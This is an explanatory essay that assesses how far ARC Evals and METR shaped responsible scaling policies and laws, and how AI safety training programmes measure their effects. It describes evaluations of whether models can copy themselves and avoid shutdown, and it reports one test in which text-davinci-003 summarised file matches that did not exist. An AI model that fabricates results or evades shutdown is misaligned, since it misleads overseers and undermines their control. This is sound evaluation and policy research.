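A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could do something dangerous, either at a person's direction or on its own. In early 2023 Beth Barnes, who led the ARC Evals team at the Alignment Research Center, argued that such tests could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. A developer might build a catastrophic system because it wrongly believed the system was safe, or because it feared that a competitor would build something dangerous first. Reliable tests would correct the mistaken belief. They could also ease the competitive pressure if developers agreed beforehand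 which results would require them to add protections or stop.

Barnes's team began by testing whether a model could replicate autonomously, which meant obtaining resources, copying itself to new computers and avoiding being shut down. They gave models a way to run commands and start further copies, then set them tasks such as writing a phishing message or setting up a server. Text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that figured in the argument over RLHF, was far from succeeding. In one task it searched a file, got an empty result, and wrote a summary of matches that didn't exist.

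Barnes also planned to influence policy. Her team would write good standards before governments became heavily involved, persuade some friendly companies to adopt them, and then ask governments to make them mandatory. She thought officials would be glad to use work someone else had already done, but said she wasn't sure exactly how the work would have an effect. By the time of *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, her team had become a separate non-profit, METR, and was recommending which protections should follow from which test results.

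The team had published its template for companies on 26 September 2023, in METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop training or releasing more capable models. The template covers limits on capability, protections, evaluations, a planned response if a model passes a limit, and accountability. ARC Evals thought it realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and that experience with these policies would later improve regulation. The forecast is hard to score because ARC Evals gave no probabilities.

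### Six outcomes

Suppose a foundation wants to know which changes in the handling of dangerous AI capabilities ARC Evals and METR helped bring about. The table lists six outcome statements, each with a grade for the evidence that the team contributed. "Strong" means that whoever made the change credits the team and other evidence agrees. "Moderate" means that only others credit the team, but it had some contact with the people involved or the result closely resembles its work. "Weak" means that the evidence is a general resemblance and second-hand testimony.

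| Who changed what, when and where | Why it matters | How the team may have contributed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in San Francisco, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 | It was the first company to publish a policy of this kind | Supplied the framework and advice on testing autonomy | Strong |
| OpenAI, in San Francisco, published a Preparedness Framework in December 2023 | The maker of ChatGPT set risk levels above which it would not release a model | Tested GPT-4 for OpenAI; helped Anthropic set an example | Moderate |
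| Google DeepMind, in London, published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 | All three leading developers now had such a policy | Helped Anthropic set an example | Moderate |
| Sixteen companies, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promised to publish frameworks | The practice spread to companies in Asia, Europe and the Middle East | Developed the idea that the British government took up | Moderate |
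| Experts appointed by the European Union completed a Code of Practice in July 2025 | Companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act | Helped create the company policies it resembles | Weak |
| California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it | Helped create those policies; may have advised the bill's author | Moderate |

### Anthropic's policy

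The first outcome has all four kinds of evidence an evaluator might look for: shared wording, a named acknowledgement, staff involvement and testimony. Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. When announcing the policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its expertise, particularly on tests of autonomy, and credited it with originating the broader framework. These acknowledgements rule out the possibility that the influence ran the other way, even though Anthropic published a week before ARC Evals did.

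The testimony comes from Holden Karnofsky, who describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) working with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. He later joined Anthropic and led a rewrite of its policy.

It is less clear that Anthropic needed ARC Evals to have a policy at all. A forum question, *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible commitments that it planned to make?*, quotes an Anthropic announcement from 8 March 2023, soon after Barnes had made her case in public. In it, Anthropic said it planned to commit to developing models beyond a certain capability threshold only if they could meet safety standards. Anthropic may have had the same idea independently, or the two groups may already have been discussing it, since ARC was testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by then.

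Governments may also have prompted Anthropic to publish its safety policy. The company said that its initial safety measures overlapped significantly with commitments it had recently made to the White House. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support for such policies, agreed that they were key, and said that "this" had motivated the company to publish its own. "This" could refer to the government's support or to the company's own view that the policies were key. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, Anthropic's chief executive gave another reason, which was that risks were hard to measure when AI was moving so quickly.

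These explanations are compatible. It is still reasonable to claim that ARC Evals shaped the form of Anthropic's policy and its tests for autonomy, but Anthropic would probably have published some kind of safety commitment anyway.

### How the idea spread

*We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) describes the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as having similar "bones". Each company watches for specified dangerous capabilities, though each has its own name for the thresholds. Anthropic (2026) says that its policy encouraged the other two to adopt theirs, but Anthropic has an interest in claiming this credit. METR's share of the credit depends on whether METR influenced Anthropic.

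ARC also has a direct link to OpenAI, which let it test GPT-4 for autonomous replication before releasing the model in March 2023. "Model autonomy" then became one of the four risk categories in OpenAI's framework. The direct evidence for Google DeepMind is weaker. METR says on its website that it has worked with both companies to pilot risk assessments, but that doesn't show who influenced their policies.

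The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a serious rival explanation. TIME (2023) reports that the summit secured descriptions of the leading developers' safety policies, many of which fell short of the government's list of best practices. OpenAI announced the team responsible for its framework the week before the summit. The timing therefore fits government pressure at least as well as it fits imitation of Anthropic.

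Two earlier events probably affected all six outcomes. ChatGPT's release made AI an urgent subject for politicians. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of all three companies signed it. Anecdotally, people in Washington often credit the statement with making politicians take an interest. These events help explain why companies and governments acted when they did, but not why so many chose the same design, in which test results determine which protections a developer needs. METR therefore has a much stronger claim to credit for the design than for the decision to act.

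Even there it has competitors. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* describes the research centre's paper on regulating frontier AI (the most capable models) as among the earliest and most thorough treatments of the case, and adds that expert witnesses cited it to both houses of the US Congress. The British government also wrote its own guidance on "responsible capability scaling" in October 2023. But *Responsible Scaling*, by Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, compares Anthropic's policy with that guidance and calls Anthropic's the original example of such a policy. A plausible path runs from ARC Evals to Anthropic and the British government, and from there to Seoul, where Britain was a co-host. The promises companies made in Seoul are very close to ARC Evals' five parts: to set thresholds, assess their models against them, plan protections, decide what to do if a model crossed a threshold, and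 be accountable.

A footnote in the 2023 template is some of the best evidence for the later outcomes. ARC Evals wrote that it had been consulting several parties about responsible scaling, and the footnote points to statements by Anthropic, the British technology secretary Michelle Donelan and the California state senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. ARC Evals could not have written the footnote to claim credit for Seoul or SB 53, because neither existed yet. However, the footnote doesn't show what ARC Evals told any of them or who raised the idea first.

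### Credit for laws and codes

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund say that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and European regulation. Anthropic makes the slightly weaker claim that the principles behind these frameworks helped inform early AI policy.

In Karnofsky's experience of policy discussions, officials care a great deal about whether a safety practice would hold the industry back, so it is much easier to require something that companies already do. This seems a good explanation of SB 53 and its limits. Karnofsky notes that the most promising regulation largely requires companies to have some kind of safety policy, but that nobody has come close to passing a law that demands ambitious protections or a pause.

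California's own politics also influenced the law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Wiener, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report recommended greater transparency, which became the main theme of SB 53. METR therefore gets a moderate grade for an early contact and for helping create the practice that the law copied, but little credit for getting the law passed.

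The European case is weaker. The AI Act already required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, so the drafters of the Code had to describe some such procedure. One of the vice-chairs, Markus Anderljung, came from GovAI. METR says it provides technical assistance to the European AI Office but does not say when this began, and helping to apply the Code would not show that METR helped write it. An evaluator could settle this quite easily by asking the drafters which documents they worked from.

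### Commitments weakened, missed or reworded

Wilson-Grau and Britt tell evaluators to ask explicitly for negative outcomes. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) supplies several. The company's original policy had AI Safety Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. ASL-3 covered models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy. Since then Anthropic has made these changes, among others:

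- In October 2024 it stopped treating autonomous replication as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards and made it a "checkpoint" for further tests. It also doubled the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six.
- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level before developing models at the level below. In 2023 it had promised to write its ASL-4 measures before reaching ASL-3.
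- In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. It activated ASL-3 protections the same month.
- In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Security strong enough to stop state-backed theft became a recommendation for the whole industry.
- In July 2026 it specified that its threshold for automated AI research doesn't apply when overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI is making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It also narrowed the group of staff certain to see unredacted risk reports.

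The greatest loss was the pause commitment, which Anthropic in 2023 had called perhaps the most notable part of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under the July 2026 version, Anthropic will delay development if it has a significant lead in highly capable models, or if it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. Otherwise, it says it would strongly consider a pause.

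People who know the policy well disagree about whether this is a negative outcome. Williams and Freund think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return. But they came to think honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They point out that Anthropic hasn't lowered its existing protections and now publishes reports on its overall risk. Karnofsky calls the change an improvement and says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. ARC Evals' own template had included an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead. An evaluator can fairly record the change as a weaker commitment, because Anthropic promises less than it did, and leave open whether the old promise was worth keeping.

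METR didn't cause most of these changes, which mainly show that an outcome can weaken after it has been harvested. But the design METR promoted does give a company's staff a strong reason to avoid a test result that could oblige the company to stop training models. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* takes his account as a sign that safety policies do face commercial pressure. The pressure to avoid such test results does count as a negative outcome in Wilson-Grau and Britt's sense, and a logic model running from tests to commitments to safety would have left it out.

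The tests have also been less decisive than Barnes hoped. Anthropic says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, and more powerful models become available before longer studies finish.

Other companies have missed or loosened commitments. The Seoul signatories, who eventually numbered twenty, were supposed to publish their frameworks by a summit in Paris in February 2025. According to Williams and Freund, twelve companies had done so by March 2026. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

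Perhaps the most surprising result is that the idea of tying protections to thresholds spread to a dozen companies and into law, while Anthropic demoted its threshold for autonomous replication after thirteen months. Barnes's team had tested autonomous replication first, and Anthropic had thanked the team most specifically for its work on that subject.

### How far to trust the harvest

Successes are easier to find than failures because they leave documents. A company that heard about responsible scaling in 2023 and did nothing would not appear in a search for safety policies. Wilson-Grau and Britt acknowledge that a harvest captures only outcomes its informants know about, and that programme staff are less likely to remember and report the bad ones. They advise telling staff that a list of only positive outcomes suggests either the claims aren't credible or the programme isn't taking enough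 risks.

Asking people about outcomes can reveal harms as well as benefits. BetterEvaluation's *Outcome harvesting* describes an evaluation that harvested 46 outcomes from a project for women garment workers in Bangladesh. The evaluation found that the workers had gained more than in the charity's earlier projects, but that encouraging them to make demands had put them at considerable risk.

For AI policies, a better safeguard would be to fix the list of organisations before looking for changes. An evaluator who started with the twenty Seoul signatories would have to record a result for each one, including the eight that hadn't published a framework. Starting from famous policies can also cause an evaluator to miss a success. In July 2023 several companies promised the White House to test whether their models could copy themselves. That promise is closer to what ARC Evals was doing than the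 European Code is, and it deserves its own outcome statement.

Nearly all the informants have something to gain. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR says it has continued to help companies develop their safety policies and asks for funding on the order of $5 million for each of its three main areas of work. Anthropic benefits from being seen as the company that others follow. Karnofsky helped invent the idea, formerly co-led a foundation that supported ARC, and is married to Anthropic's president. His testimony is still valuable, especially where he criticises a design he had promoted. GovAI, where Williams and Freund work, itself claims to have influenced regulation.

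The best people to substantiate the claims would be the drafters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Wiener's staff and the people who wrote the European Code. They have little reason to flatter METR. An evaluator should ask them where their ideas came from before showing them an outcome statement. The form that Wilson-Grau and Britt suggest names the programme and asks for agreement, and a busy official might tick "partially agree" out of politeness.

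BetterEvaluation adds that the method isn't intended for projects that closely follow a theory of change. METR's work partly followed one, since friendly companies adopted the standards first and a government later made something like them mandatory, much as Barnes had proposed. Contribution analysis would test the links in that part more thoroughly. Outcome harvesting is more useful for what Barnes didn't plan, such as the pressure on risk assessments.

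The six outcomes also don't show that AI systems became safer, because all of them are documents or promises. A company could comply with some of them by writing a poor framework and following it. The best evidence of a practical effect again comes from Karnofsky, who believes that Anthropic's policy made its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Several departments had to cooperate to build the filters, keep them running and handle customers' complaints, and he doubts that this would have happened without a public goal. But he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort, and he worries that a similar push to protect the models from theft drew attention away from routine security. The filters also address misuse by people, while the tests Barnes began with were about models acting on their own.

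## Movement of people: what AI safety training programmes contribute

Several people behind responsible scaling policies have moved between organisations. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, where Beth Barnes's team began. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Holden Karnofsky went from funding such work to rewriting Anthropic's policy. Both took ideas and contacts with them. A harvest of published documents easily misses this kind of influence, because a person can change how a team works without anyone writing it down.

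Funders have spent at least $70 million on programmes that train people for AI safety work, according to the evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters. The logic model behind that spending is short:

training → job in AI safety → more safety research → safer AI

Nobody can directly observe the last stage of a linear logic model for these programmes, so they usually report the second stage, measured as the percentage of alumni who have safety jobs. That percentage doesn't account for what the same people would have done without the training.

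### What people take with them

Alumni can spread research by bringing methods that their next employer may lack and by working with people they met during training. In a 2024 survey by MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, 63% of respondents had met a collaborator through the programme. A place on a selective programme is also a credential. An employer with hundreds of applications and few people to read them can use it to first screen applicants, which saves time even if the employer would have hired the same person anyway.

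When MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025, 32 credited it with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CVs, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Skills had the highest count, although according to the survey's written summary, alumni named them less often than connections and credentials. Credentials rank first only if CVs and references are added together.

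Some alumni start organisations. One told MATS that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, would not exist without the programme. The founders of another group, Timaeus, thought that something like their research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. These are among the best cases for a programme having made a difference, since a new organisation creates jobs instead of filling existing ones. But the organisers of AI Safety Camp, an older programme, also list two Apollo founders among their alumni, so a funder who adds up the two programmes' reports will count Apollo twice.

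Alumni also connect institutions. MATS lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the evaluator METR and the British government's AI Security Institute among the employers of its alumni. Shared training may help a laboratory and a regulator agree on how to test a model, but it may also make an evaluator reluctant to criticise friends from the programme.

### What the alumni surveys can show

MATS said in its advertisement for summer 2026 that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. The 2024 survey went to alumni of the first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of those who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control (keeping a model safe even if it is misaligned) and 29% did alignment research independently, a similar total of 78%.

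The survey's 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni in total. The true share who worked on alignment could be anywhere from about 36%, if no non-respondents did, to about 90%, if all of them did. It is probably in the upper half of that range, but the survey alone isn't enough to establish that.

MATS also asked what difference it had made, and 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Another 14% said that MATS had brought it forward by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six months. Thomas-Walters objects that "possibly" and "probably" are very different answers. She also notes that 30% of alumni would have come without any stipend, which was then $4,800 a month. She argues that such determined people are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway, so MATS may be measuring how well it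 selects participants. Her suspicion is reasonable, but people may also be willing to work unpaid because they value the training more than the money.

A smaller follow-up had less encouraging results. In 2024, 36 fellows stayed on for a four-month extension, and MATS heard from 18 of them about five months after it ended. Of these, 61% worked full-time on AI safety and three were out of work. Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier laboratory (a company that builds the most capable models), but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. It called the unemployment a partial failure of its own preparation.

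The 2025 survey of MATS alumni had 123 respondents, but it adds little evidence about jobs. A table lists every respondent from the most recent cohort as working at a frontier laboratory and 94% of them as working at an AI safety organisation, while the accompanying text gives a figure of 50–80% or more for safety organisations across cohorts. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

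### Tracking people who don't answer

Evaluators can get around low survey response rates by looking up participants' careers themselves. AI Safety Camp, which places newcomers in short, mentored research projects, commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, which Holton and Yagudin published in January 2024. Only 24 participants, about a tenth of the total, answered their survey, so they also traced the careers of 101 people from three camps, whether or not they had replied.

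Holton and Yagudin found that 21 of the 101 participants had published nothing before the camp but had published on AI or AI safety after it, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. They then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, which left eight (7.9%) whose careers had plausibly changed direction. From this they estimated that the camp turned 5–10% of participants into safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, and they gave that range a 70% chance of being right.

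The organisers proposed to spend $60,000 to $300,000 a year on about 100 participants. Each additional researcher would therefore cost between $6,000 (on the low budget, if 10% of participants became additional researchers) and $60,000 (on the high budget, if 5% did). For comparison, a year of grant-funded training for one would-be safety researcher cost about $53,000.

A different reading of the same evidence would widen the range further. In the survey, four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. If it was pivotal for nobody else among the 249 participants, the rate falls to 1.6%, and the cost rises to between about $38,000 and $190,000. Holton and Yagudin had reasons to prefer 7.9%, but they reached it by judging each career individually, without a comparison group. They acknowledge that people already interested in AI safety choose to attend, so someone who first published afterwards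 may have done so anyway. Arb's two directors are alumni of the camp, although Holton, who carried out the assessment, worked independently of them.

### Research years per dollar

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, took the logic model to its conclusion and put a number on every link. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefit in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year's full-time work by a research scientist of average ability, now, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). The model multiplies these factors together over a career of up to 60 years:

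research years per participant = role × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

benefit = participants × (research years with the programme − research years without it)

The Center counts a professor as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of one. In its simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and would then work for 58 years on a relevant topic instead of an irrelevant one. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 expected research years per student and 11.6 in all, or 58 research years per million dollars.

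The table combines the Center's estimates for real student programmes with those from its companion model for professionals. NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference. The last row is a hypothetical grant included for comparison.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for school pupils | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
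| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| One very able scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

Taken literally, the Center for AI Safety's ranking implies that the best use of a million dollars is to hold about 190 social events. The social scored so well because it cost roughly $15 a head and attracted many professors, each of whom the Center assumed would shift their research very slightly towards safety for years afterwards. The Center knew that a social would scale badly and warned against treating the ranking as a verdict. But the estimate of 150 research years depends entirely on that shift, which nobody measured.

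The results also vary widely with the assumptions. The estimate for the undergraduate stipends is 560 research years per million dollars when the model includes only costs and participant numbers. Adding career prospects raises it to 2,600, and adding ability and relevance raises it to 18,000. Productivity, people leaving AI and a 20% annual discount on future research then cut it to 340. The Center says that most of the inputs came from "a short moment of thought", later adjusted for consistency, and that the model may leave out threshold effects and interactions between programmes. The model is useful for finding the assumption that matters most, but it can't show whether a programme works, because the modeller has to assume how much the programme changes a participant's career.

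### An audit of 17 programmes

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examines how such programmes measure their own effects. Thomas-Walters had no stake in any of them and was new to AI safety. She used AI to search for what 17 programmes had published, then checked every figure against the original page.

| Practice | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison group, control group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
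| Published the response rate for the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Published a full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Chose their outcome measures before a cohort began | 0 |
| Published caveats beside their headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual relied on participants' own opinions. Thomas-Walters found some of the strongest figures in the least detailed sources. LASR Labs claimed in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security, and the Talos Fellowship gave its 70% figure in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact, which had raised $35 million, said that a quarter of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months but didn't define the term or explain how it counted them.

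Thomas-Walters suggests that programmes with less funding are more rigorous, since AI Safety Camp had one of the smallest budgets and was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The evidence for this is thin. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that MATS has the most money of these programmes and publishes a good deal. He added that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. The audit could count only public evidence, so better studies may exist, but applicants and other donors can't use them while they remain unpublished.

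### Would they have come anyway, and would someone else have done the job?

Suppose a fellow finishes a programme and an AI safety organisation hires her. Thomas-Walters argues that the field has grown only if both of these are true:

- She would not have got there without the programme.
- The organisation would not have found someone equally good.

A training programme adds a researcher to AI safety only if the graduate would not have found a safety job anyway and the employer would not have filled the job equally well with someone else. For example, suppose 100 alumni have safety jobs and 60 would have found such jobs without the programme. If employers would have filled half of the other 40 jobs equally well, the programme has added 20 researchers, although it can truthfully report 100 placements.

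None of the 17 programmes had published anything about whether employers could have hired someone as good as their participants. The closest example Thomas-Walters found came from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, which noted 15 cases in which an organisation had hired a candidate it wasn't otherwise considering. She suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an appointment, who the other finalists were and how they would have filled the job without the person they chose. The answer probably varies with seniority. She cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research programmes in 2026, in a field with a greater shortage of experienced mentors and managers than of junior researchers. If that is right, employers could easily replace many junior hires.

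Not all alumni fill a vacancy, however. For the 29% of MATS respondents who worked independently, the equivalent question is whether their grants would otherwise have paid for someone equally good. Employers also create some safety jobs because a suitable person is available, so the number of vacancies depends partly on the training programmes.

### Comparing near misses

All 17 programmes reject most applicants and keep applicants' details. Thomas-Walters therefore proposes a near-miss comparison, in which an evaluator follows people who were narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected. If selectors can barely tell the two groups apart, a later difference between them is probably due to the programme.

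Regression discontinuity is the more exact form of this design. It requires a score and a cut-off. Without the programme, applicants' later careers should improve smoothly as their scores rise, so a sudden jump at the cut-off is an estimate of the programme's effect:

effect = success rate just above the cut-off − success rate just below it

In this invented example, several programmes pool their records, and all of them accept applicants who score 70 or more out of 100. Eighteen months later, an evaluator looks up who works full-time on AI safety.

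| Score | Accepted? | Applicants | Working in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | No | 40 | 14 (35%) |
| 65–69 | No | 40 | 18 (45%) |
| 70–74 | Yes | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| 75–79 | Yes | 40 | 30 (75%) |

The programmes could advertise that 70% of these alumni work in AI safety. Comparing the score bands just above and just below the cut-off reduces the apparent effect to 20 percentage points. This is still an overestimate, because the rate rises by ten points from one band to the next on each side of the cut-off, so higher-scoring applicants are more likely to work in AI safety whether or not they are accepted. Extending each trend to the cut-off score of 70 gives 50% for people just rejected and 60% for people just accepted, so the estimated effect is ten points.

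With so few people, the margin of error on that estimate is about 34 points either way, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a harm. Reducing the margin to ten points would take around 1,800 applicants in these four bands. MATS takes about 120 fellows at a time, ARENA takes 30 and LASR Labs takes 12 to 16, so Thomas-Walters wants programmes to pool their data. Pooling would give an average effect across the programmes but little information about any one of them.

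### Whether the design fits

Records from MATS support the idea that selection is close to random for borderline applicants. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who was accepted but not how mentors rated them. The ratings cover only people MATS accepted, and differences are harder to predict within a group that selection has already made more alike.

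The same records make regression discontinuity look less practical than the audit suggests. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes how it chose fellows for summer 2026. About 2,200 people applied, and a language model scored their applications. Roughly the top 600 went on to mentors, and MATS also let more than 100 people through by other routes. Mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers. Scoring above the cutoff therefore only got an applicant considered by mentors. Among applicants for empirical research who had advanced in the regular way, mentors ranked none of the 14 with the lowest scores. An evaluator comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff would have two groups in which almost nobody got a place.

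A better comparison is between the last person on each mentor's list to get an offer and the first person on the waiting list. MATS had about 63 people on its waiting list in 2026, so an evaluator would need several cohorts to get enough cases.

Someone whom MATS narrowly rejects may also join a rival programme, or MATS itself a year later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants in 2026 had applied before. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships and found that over 10% of fellows had gone on to do another. An evaluator can deal with reapplications by grouping people according to their first decision. Rival programmes are harder to handle, because the comparison then estimates what MATS adds over the next best option, which is what a donor to MATS needs to know. But if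 every programme were equally good, each could show an effect of zero even though the programmes together had doubled the size of the field.

Randomly choosing among good applicants would avoid the problem of the missing cut-off. Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to help animals, showed that this is possible in two trials, where it randomly offered half the applicants a one-hour call or a nine-week online course and turned the rest away. Six months later, the invited groups reported more promising changes on most measures. But people in the control groups were less likely to answer the final survey, which may have distorted the comparison, and Rethink Priorities found no statistically significant differences when it reanalysed the data. The charity also checked participants' jobs on LinkedIn, a source Thomas-Walters recommends because it covers people who ignore surveys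 and isn't biased by their gratitude.

### The argument with MATS

Kidd replied in the discussion beneath the audit that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, so whether they would have arrived eventually is the wrong test. Thomas-Walters answered that focusing on speed makes the study easier. The time until someone's first safety job is on record, and an evaluator can compare it between fellows and applicants who narrowly missed selection. She seems right, and a gain of six months would show up even if everyone in both groups eventually found a job.

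Kidd was more worried about experiments. When a commenter who works in global health suggested that MATS randomise one intake, he objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows and would want to work only with the best. He thought that only a few years remained before AI matched the full range of human abilities, so a slightly weaker cohort could do serious damage, and 6 to 18 months was too long to wait for results. These are real objections to a randomised trial, but they have little force against a study of old records, which doesn't affect who gets in. The 2023 and 2024 cohorts have also already had the time that Kidd says their best work needs.

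The hardest objection to near-miss studies is that they overlook rare successes. A member of ML4Good, a charity that runs eight-day residential bootcamps, said that out of 15 participants the best three often achieve more than the other 12 combined. A near-miss study compares the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth, so it doesn't measure the programme's effect on the best three. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. She accepted that her design measures the effect only for applicants near the cutoff, which helps a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but not whether it should exist.

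If selectors often miss future stars, some of those stars will be near the cut-off, and a large enough study would include them. Otherwise, the study would capture only a small part of what the programme does. The ML4Good member had never seen someone from the bottom tenth of an intake finish in the top tenth. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers, in which the two who did best had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average". Neither piece of evidence is strong, but programmes could easily check how well selectors do by comparing old application scores with what people went on to do.

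Other commenters warned that a programme could run the comparison privately and publish it only if the result was flattering. Registering the outcome measures in advance would help, as would having someone classify people's jobs without knowing who was accepted. The commenters also warned that readers might take an uncertain result as proof that a programme had failed, when the study had been too small to detect a worthwhile effect. Thomas-Walters says that programmes need either fresh consent or a documented legal justification to use applicants' details in research, because applicants supplied them only for selection.

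The charity ML4Good said the audit had prompted it to publish an impact assessment that it had previously shown only to a funder. The assessment includes a response rate, a cost per outcome and caveats, and ML4Good chose its measures before surveying alumni. There was no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim for one with its next cohort. An outcome harvest could include the publication, and ML4Good's statement that the audit prompted it is better evidence of influence than most of the programmes have.

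### When a safety job may not help

All these methods count a job in AI safety as a success. Holton and Yagudin state that they assume more safety research is good, but people in the field disagree about whether some of these jobs are beneficial. Three alumni in the 2024 MATS report described their jobs as "working/interning on AI capabilities". Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining teams, which build the underlying models, and one of those two described the work as both alignment and pretraining. A believer in Anthropic's mission might see such a job as influence at the centre of a leading company, while a critic might see it as the loss of a trained researcher to the AI race.

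The disagreement became public in 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers left OpenAI and Anthropic in February with warnings about the risks. On 9 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention surged in the following days and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called for such departures in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

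A logic model that counts placements would record Coxon's departure as a loss. Yet his resignation may have influenced public debate more than most research papers do, partly because he had worked at the company he was warning about. It was also one cause among several. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which had since dried out as AI incidents and breakthroughs raised the stakes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, unlike in earlier departures. Comparing February with September can't separate these explanations, because both conditions had changed.

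If Bengio is right, a programme that sends its best alumni to frontier laboratories may be doing harm with each placement it reports as a success. The case for staying at a laboratory rests on work that only insiders can do, such as the filters against chemical and biological weapons that Karnofsky credits to Anthropic's safety policy. The effect of leaving also depends on who fills the vacancy. If the company can easily hire someone just as skilled but less worried, a resignation doesn't slow it down, and the team loses a person who might have objected. An evaluator can't settle this disagreement by counting placements, but can report where alumni went and what they do there, so that readers with different views of the laboratories can judge the programme's effect for themselves.

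## Causal loop diagrams: how funding, talent and credibility drive AI safety's growth

A near-miss comparison measures a programme's effect on individual applicants but misses effects on the field as a whole, such as fellows later becoming mentors who train others. A causal loop diagram shows circles of cause and effect like this one. Evaluators use it to work out why a field grows or stalls, and where extra money or people would help most.

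### Arrows, signs and loops

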